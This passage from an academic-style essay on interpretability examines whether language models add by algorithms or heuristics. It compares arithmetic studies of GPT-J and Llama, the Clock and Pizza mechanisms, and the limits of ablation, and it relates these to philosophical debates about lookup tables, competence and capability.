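GPT-J got 23% of additions right in one study and 80.5% in the other. These figures are compatible. About 11% of the pairs in the first study have both numbers below 100. If GPT-J got 80.5% of those right, they would add about 9 percentage points to its overall score, and it would need to get only about 16% of the rest right to reach 23%. But Kantamneni and Tegmark also report that models did significantly worse without the added instruction, so the prompt must account for some of the gap, though finding out how much would require a rerun.

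Small differences in the prompt and the range of numbers can also reverse the conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B got 98% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study and 95% in Feucht and colleagues' study. An investigator who allows errors on up to 3% of sums would conclude from the first result that the model can add and from the second that it cannot.

At a tolerance of 5%, the Llama models pass on addition in all three studies that report accuracy, and GPT-J fails in both that include it. So the studies disagree about whether the models use heuristics or an algorithm, not about how often the models are right. Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" for a procedure that works on every input, while Kantamneni and Tegmark use it for a procedure with definite steps. In the second sense, GPT-J could be using an algorithm, the Clock, and still get a fifth of its sums wrong.

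Some of the disagreement about neurons also disappears. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to sums between about 240 and 270. A wave with a period of 100 would rise and fall six times over answers from 0 to 600, so it cannot describe a neuron that fires in only one range. But Kantamneni and Tegmark used sums no larger than 198, which is below this neuron's range. They also found that GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. The Clock account may therefore be right for small numbers but incomplete for larger ones.

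The choice of task function matters as well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers all questions about months correctly when the starting month's number and the number of months to add sum to at most 12, but only 36.3% when the sums run up to 96. Feucht and colleagues report 82% when both numbers run from 1 to 12. Of those 144 questions, 66 have a sum of at most 12. If the model gets all 66 right, it must get about 67% of the others right to reach 82%, so the 100% and 82% figures are compatible.

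Many of the errors arise after the addition. Feucht and colleagues took internal states from questions about months that the model had answered incorrectly and substituted them into ordinary sums. The model then gave the correct total 63% of the time. In those cases, it would pass a test of addition but fail a test of naming the month.

Other apparent evidence favours neither account. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% are ten too low and 28% are ten too high. The Clock predicts such errors because numbers ten apart, such as 85 and 95, have the same positions on the circles for *T* = 2, 5 and 10. However, a bag of heuristics would make the same errors if it got the last digit right but the range wrong. The errors do count against the column method. If GPT-J were failing to carry, answers that are ten too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but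 Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they are not.

It is still disputed whether the heuristics are independent of one another or parts of one coordinated calculation. A direct test would replace each important neuron with the simple rule that Nikankin and colleagues assigned to it, then replace the neurons with waves instead, and compare accuracy on the same sums. None of the four studies did this for the heuristics. The comparison should treat numbers above and below 100 separately, since the better description may differ between them.

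### Explanations that fit equally well

Two explanations can also conflict when every setting is the same and both fit perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

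The researchers tested two candidate algorithms on the network, and both achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Each algorithm also fitted the network in several places. Then the researchers started from the network instead, looking for parts that could compute the function alone. They found many, and for each one they found several consistent ways to interpret its neurons.

Choosing a domain and a tolerance cannot settle this conflict, because the domain already includes all four possible inputs, the network makes no errors, and every explanation fits perfectly. However, explanations can tie easily on this task, since a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail when there are so few inputs to swap. A larger domain would rule out more wrong algorithms, but a larger network has more places where they could fit, especially if researchers allow flexible alignment maps. No one knows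 how common such ties are in language models.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether anyone needs a unique explanation. One could ask only that an explanation predict what the network does or help people control it. This is often enough for judging generality, because two algorithms that both give the right answer on the whole domain lead to the same verdict there. The choice between them does matter for the coverage of a mechanism, since one perfect explanation may describe a single procedure where another describes several. It also matters when extending the claim to new inputs on which the two algorithms differ.

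Some kinds of evidence are particularly likely to fit competing explanations equally well. For example, regular waves in how a model represents numbers are only weak evidence of modular arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model it examined, including simple word embeddings. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer did, yet its representations of numbers with different last digits were far harder to tell apart. The peaks can also depend on small choices in the analysis. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a wave of period 2 in GPT-J when they analysed 360 numbers, but not 361. Their case for the Clock therefore rests on the substitution experiments.

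### What ablation can get wrong

Removing a part of a network can put the rest into a state that never arises in normal use. One of the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B helps mark even sums, and its activity is always negative. The ablation sets that activity to zero, a value it never normally has. Errors that follow might come from the loss of information or from the unfamiliar state.

The same worry applies to experiments that strengthen a signal. To steer Llama's answers by moving its state around the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to scale the circles up to ten times their normal size. They think the circles alone may not fully override later steps. The company Goodfire's plain-language account of the same work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

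Removing neurons might damage an ability only by disturbing the network in general. Testing other abilities is a partial safeguard, because a general disturbance should harm them about as much. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which removing arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact.

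Backup parts cause the opposite error. Suppose two parts each add 3 points to the score of the correct answer, which needs a lead of 2 points to win. Removing either part leaves the answer unchanged, so each seems unnecessary, but removing both makes the network fail. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues found that removing one heuristic lowered accuracy by only 29 points, which they explain by noting that other heuristics still supported the correct answer. The drop is therefore a poor measure of how much that heuristic normally contributes.

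The choice of score matters too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that small, reasonable changes in how researchers ablate a network often produce significantly different faithfulness scores for a circuit. Kantamneni and Tegmark later met a related problem when studying arithmetic in GPT-J, where ablating some neurons raised the average score of the correct answer but lowered accuracy. They suspect that some sums gained a lot while others gained nothing. For example, if ablation adds 5 points to the correct answer on half the sums and takes 1 point from it on the other half, the average rises by 2 points. But if the correct answer had led by less than 1 point on every sum in the second half, accuracy falls to 50%.

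Such problems are smaller when researchers can test every input. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studied small models trained on addition and subtraction modulo *p*, using all *p*² pairs of numbers. A few waves were enough to preserve the models' solution, and removing those waves lowered accuracy by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points. Because the tests covered every pair and showed that the waves were both sufficient and necessary, a different choice of inputs could change little about the result. The researchers still do not claim that models trained in different languages use identical circuits.

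### Predicting a rule from parts that do not cause it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) present a harder case in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, because it contained no strings on which they disagree. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point. Both rules accept "(())", but only the counting rule accepts "))((".

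All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they differed on the strings that had been left out. Most followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. The graded proposal describes this difference in behaviour well. Both rules are perfect over the training distribution, but they disagree on 16% of all strings of 20 brackets, weighted equally. So if the nesting rule is the task function *f*, the counting rule is a general algorithm on the first distribution and has an error of 16% on the second.

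The conflict appears when researchers examine the networks' internals. In some networks, an attention head consistently distinguishes positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions. Li and colleagues identified these heads using only familiar strings. Networks that had them usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the presence of the heads predicted how a network would generalize. Yet when the researchers ablated the heads, they found that some types worked against the nesting rule.

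They found something similar in 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. "The cat that is sleeping can purr" should become "Can the cat that is sleeping purr?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Is". An attention pattern that reflected the sentence's structure predicted which models would choose the right verb in new sentences, but ablating the pattern did not change their choices.

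These results disagree even when the inputs and the tolerance are matched, because the tests measure different things. The attention pattern is a feature that networks that learn a certain rule tend to share, while ablation shows what a part does in one network. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where red hair is linked to how people respond to painkillers. That link can help predict a person's response even if changing their hair would have no effect on pain. The record of each test therefore needs to allow "correlation across many networks" as an entry under what the test measures.

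This exposes a limit of the graded proposal. Once an investigator has fixed *f*, X, D and ε, the proposal defines how general a network's ability is, but it does not determine which internal evidence will predict that generality on untested inputs. Huang and colleagues found that the parts that cause the correct answers were often the best guide for predicting individual answers. But in Li and colleagues' study, the effects of ablation on familiar strings were only weakly related to its effects on new ones.

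A third group of networks shows that evidence from familiar inputs can be badly misleading. On the new strings, these networks accepted any that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They cannot have used this heuristic on familiar strings, where it would have been right only 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on strings like those they had seen. If so, it determined every answer on the new strings despite having no detectable effect on the training distribution.

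To find these correlations, Li and colleagues needed many networks trained on the same task, and they knew both rules in advance. A pattern that correlates with nesting in these small transformers may not do so in networks with a different design or different training data. Researchers studying a single large language model usually have no comparable set of networks to learn from, and nobody has a complete list of the rules the model might be following.

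## Does a difference in kind remain?

Someone who thinks algorithms and heuristics differ in kind can accept every measurement so far and still object that they don't capture that difference. The clearest example supporting this view is a table of answers.

### A table with every answer

A printed table of all 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums modulo 113 is correct under every distribution D and at every tolerance ε. But like the table of sums up to 99, it does not seem to contain a method for adding.

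The graded proposal distinguishes such a table from a method by counting each entry as a mechanism that covers a single pair. But the table also works by a single procedure that covers the whole domain, finding the row for one number and the column for the other, then reading the cell. A mechanism's coverage therefore depends on whether one counts each entry or the reading procedure as the mechanism.

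Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a much larger table to argue that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour. Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up a suitable continuation. It could converse like a person, but he concludes that it has no intelligence. He defends what he calls psychologism, the view that two systems can be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

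Someone who denies that the table is an algorithm can still accept unfamiliar mechanisms. Block describes Martians who behave just like humans but whose minds work differently, as if their designer had made other engineering choices. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Similarly, the same person can accept that a network has a method if it adds by combining rotations instead of using the column method.

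In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that what matters about Block's machine is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The same approach in arithmetic would be to look for behaviour that reveals the lookup table, for example by asking for sums modulo 114. But a network trained only on sums modulo 113 would fail that test too.

A more promising reply is that tables are too big. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson assumes that people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before judging each other conscious. A table of all such conversations would be finite but far too large to fit in the observable universe, and its size would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson thinks the gap between polynomial and exponential growth matters to philosophy because it depends less on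 technical details than the gap between *n* and 2*n* steps, and is closer to what people care about than the gap between finite and infinite.

Aaronson suggests that this gap explains some distinctions that seem absolute. In 2011, 2^43,112,609 − 1 was the largest known prime. A program could certainly find the next prime after it eventually, but nobody would have called that prime known. The difference, according to Aaronson, is that we know a fast method for writing out the digits of the first prime but not the second.

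The column method is on the efficient side of this gap. A table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers needs about 10²⁰ entries, and adding a digit to each number multiplies that by 100. The column method needs the same hundred single-digit sums and the same rule for carrying, however long the numbers are.

But the gap does not separate the table from what networks learn. For addition modulo *p*, the space needed is proportional to *p* for the rotation method and *p*² for a table. Each digit added to *p* makes the rotation method about ten times larger and the table about a hundred times larger, so both grow exponentially with the number of digits and, by this standard, differ only in degree.

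One can also shrink the table in stages. The order of the two numbers doesn't matter, so 6,441 of the 12,769 entries are enough. Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so one row of 113 entries is enough with a rule for shifting it. A rule for counting from 0 to 112 and starting again can then replace that row, which leaves no stored answers. The first and last versions are clearly different, but there is no obvious stage at which the table becomes an algorithm.

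### Measuring compactness

A network's size is a poor guide to how compact its method is. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. These networks have 131,072 weights into and out of the main layer of neurons, probably enough to store every answer several times over.

Yip and colleagues instead measure how much work it takes to check an explanation of the layer. Running the layer on every pair takes roughly 228 million multiplications. They call this a null interpretation because it provides no understanding of how the layer works. They wanted to bound the layer's error from its weights, which should take only about 69,000 steps.

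They found an explanation that allows this. Each neuron contributes the area of a rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds these areas to approximate an integral that gives the answer. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3 to 5%. The quick check could prove only that the error was at most 48 to 70%, depending on the group of neurons. Any bound below 100% is informative, but these bounds are at least ten times the true error. Compactness is therefore also a matter of degree, and a more compact check can be less precise.

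Another objection to lookup tables is that someone else has already done the work. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) says that a program consisting of a huge lookup table feels like cheating, because its code already contains all the computation. We can partly check whether this objection applies to a trained network by looking at its training data. Yip and colleagues trained their networks on 80% of the pairs, and the networks got all the pairs right. A table copied from the training data would have about 700 blanks. Swapping the two numbers in each pair would fill most of them but still leave about 150, so the networks must have done more than copy.

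The graded proposal can handle the table only if we add compactness as a further measure, because *f*, X, D and ε describe only the answers, not what produces them. In adding it, we accept Block's point that behaviour is not enough, but not that there is a sharp boundary. An investigator should report both how much of the domain a mechanism covers and how compact it is. The table covers the whole domain but is not compact, while the rule of adding without carrying is compact but covers only 55% of sums of numbers up to 99.

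### Knowing a method and making mistakes

The adult who slips once in two hundred sums fails at ε = 0, but a natural objection is that she knows how to add, and her slips have nothing to do with what she knows. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations. On this view, "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, and people struggle with it because their memory is limited. If competence is all or nothing, an error rate measures performance rather than competence.

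Millière and Buckner note that many cognitive scientists doubt there is an absolute gap between competence and performance. Claims about performance limits need independent evidence, which researchers rarely provide even for humans. Without it, one could defend any theory of what a system knows by blaming every failure on a lack of memory or attention.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that a fair comparison should place similar constraints on people and machines. For example, if people may use pencil and paper for long sums, a language model should be allowed to write out its working.

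Even under fair conditions, it can be hard to tell a limited algorithm from a heuristic that fails in the same places. Repeating the test helps with people. Suppose one person gets a random 1% of single-digit sums wrong, while another always says that 9 + 9 is 19. Both get 99% right, but on a second test the first person will probably make mistakes on different sums. Repeating the test doesn't help with a network that always gives the same output for the same input.

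An investigator can instead vary the resource thought to limit the network. If the network uses an algorithm limited by its number of steps, extra steps should let it solve larger problems, by an amount that can be worked out from the algorithm. Yang and colleagues' looped network for graph connectivity passed a test of this kind, since it solved longer chains when it ran for more loops with the same weights. A rule that only compares how many links two nodes have would not improve with more loops.

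Even this test does not always give a clear verdict, as the Pizza method of modular addition shows. Like the Clock, it arranges the numbers around a circle, but instead of adding the two angles it takes the point midway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. Pairs with the same total always have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line determines the answer. *The Clock and the Pizza* gives the score for each possible answer *c* as

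|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

where *k* sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The second factor is largest for the correct answer. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other.

On a clock face, with *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, this happens for 12 of the 144 pairs, such as 1 and 7. Every answer then scores zero, so the Pizza is a heuristic that fails on 8% of the pairs. With *p* = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the first factor is never zero. In exact arithmetic the method gets all 3,481 pairs right, which makes it a general algorithm. But for nearly opposite numbers the factor falls to 0.027, and a little noise can change the answer. When *The Clock and the Pizza* reduced a trained network to one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles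 it was 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. These errors are defects in the method if the noise counts as part of it, and slips otherwise.

The graded proposal can account for performance limits if investigators report the error at several levels of a resource, such as time or the number of attempts. Someone then counts as competent if her error approaches zero as the resource grows. It either does or doesn't, so a difference in kind remains here. An adult who slips at random can bring her error as close to zero as she likes by repeating each sum and taking the most common answer, whereas a child who never learned to carry will make the same mistakes however much time she has. But nobody can observe what happens in the limit, and the problem of plus and quus arises again beyond the largest amount tested. A table that could grow without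 limit would also meet this condition, so the condition cannot replace compactness.

### Dispositions and capabilities

Philosophers have given graded accounts of related ideas, such as dispositions. In *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argue that an object is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in a suitable proportion of those cases. A sturdy concrete block with one weak corner would break if dropped on that corner at just the wrong angle, but it isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly every other fall. The account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another.

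This is close to the graded proposal, with inputs as the cases and 1 − ε as the suitable proportion. Both need a way to weight the cases. There are infinitely many ways to drop a block, so "most" of them means little without weights, which the distribution D provides. Proportions also cannot distinguish the table from the rotation method, because both answer correctly in every case.

Block distinguishes dispositions from capacities. To a first approximation, a disposition is a list of what a system would do in response to each input, while a capacity also depends on the system's internal state. A paralysed person may keep the capacity to act intelligently without being disposed to do so. Similarly, someone too tired to carry digits reliably still has the capacity to add.

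Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply a similar idea to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", which they define in a technical sense for language models. The "trying" condition is useful because a model with the capability may still fail when the prompt does not make the task clear. GPT-J, for instance, added numbers much better with a short instruction than without one.

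However, "reliably" still has to be defined by a distribution of inputs and a tolerance for errors. An investigator can also abuse the condition about trying by changing the prompt, or even retraining the model, until the model succeeds. At some point this creates a new ability instead of revealing an old one. Both accounts support treating ability as a matter of degree, but they do not address whether the ability comes from an algorithm or from heuristics.

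### Sharp steps on a continuum

A continuum can still contain distinct kinds. Water warms continuously, but ice and liquid water are different phases. One might similarly argue that a sharp bend in the precision–complexity curve marks a natural boundary between heuristics and algorithms.

Some bends clearly do not mark this boundary. The curve for the prefix task has a bend at every level, and the programs on both sides of each bend store lists of exceptions. Ye and colleagues' networks suddenly succeeded once the algorithm made up about 90% of the mixture, but that jump depended partly on the test graphs and the scoring. A step is better evidence of a real boundary if it stays in the same place when researchers change the distribution and the way they measure success.

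Research on the Clock and the Pizza shows how a sharp step can mislead. The Clock has to multiply values that represent the two numbers, which a network's attention mechanism makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute. *The Clock and the Pizza* varied the strength of attention from none to full and measured how far the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers, as it should in the Pizza but not in the Clock. As attention increased, the networks switched sharply from what looked like the Pizza to what looked like the Clock, but the study also suggested that hybrids might exist, in which some circles work one way and some the other.

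Later work made this distinction less clear. Yip and colleagues examined a network of the Pizza type and found that the Clock formula fitted its outputs better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula. The main part of its neurons' response followed the Pizza formula, but most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice the main frequency. This wave added to the correct answer's score when the two numbers were nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza formula is weak, so the outputs looked like those of a Clock.

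In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined a Clock and a Pizza network that the original researchers had published. In both, the activity of a group of first-layer neurons formed a flat disc, as expected of a Pizza, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

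A network that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus instead, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain the two shapes with a theorem about neurons that add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. If the two waves have the same phase in every neuron, the result is a two-dimensional disc. Otherwise it is a torus, which needs four dimensions.

In practice this difference is gradual, although it looks like a difference in kind. Suppose the two phases differ by an angle δ in every neuron and are otherwise evenly spread. The two extra dimensions then account for a share sin²(δ/2) of the variation, which is 0.8% when δ is 10° and 50% when it is 90°. When δ is 10°, the network strictly has a torus, but almost any measurement would show a disc.

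The two types of network did differ slightly. By one measure of how differently their neurons' phases were distributed, they were about 0.02 apart, while both were about 0.1 from a network that simply adds the representations of the two numbers. Even the smaller difference was statistically significant, so whether the two types count as the same depends on how small a difference we are willing to ignore. The contrast measured in the original study still needs an explanation, since networks with similar first layers can differ elsewhere. The distinction may remain, but the sharp switch no longer looks like good evidence for two separate algorithms.

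### When two networks share an algorithm

The answer also depends on how much detail one includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. To illustrate the theorem, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 meets both conditions.

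A prime such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, so the networks use an approximate version. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on that group's circle, and together the groups identify a single number. The number of groups grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard method of searching a graph, which is the same method whether a programmer uses a linked list or a queue.

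Under Sun and Toneva's general criterion, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply it without knowing the algorithms, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether the internal states of one network's variants are any closer to that network's states than to the other network's. A score near 1 means this comparison does not distinguish the two networks.

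They tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks implemented six procedures, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates in other ways. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Average scores were 0.43 within the group of sorting procedures but 0.01 between the two groups. By this measure, two procedures can share a broad strategy without being the same, so whether two algorithms are the same can also be a matter of degree.

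Sun and Toneva also prove that the criterion needs a fixed level of detail. If any level is allowed, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, because both fit the trivial description that maps inputs directly to outputs. Adding detail can separate networks that differ only in how they carry out the same steps. Anyone who says that two networks use the same algorithm therefore has to state the level of description. The Clock, the Pizza and a printed table are all the same at the level of inputs and outputs, but only the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm at the level of the approximate remainder theorem.
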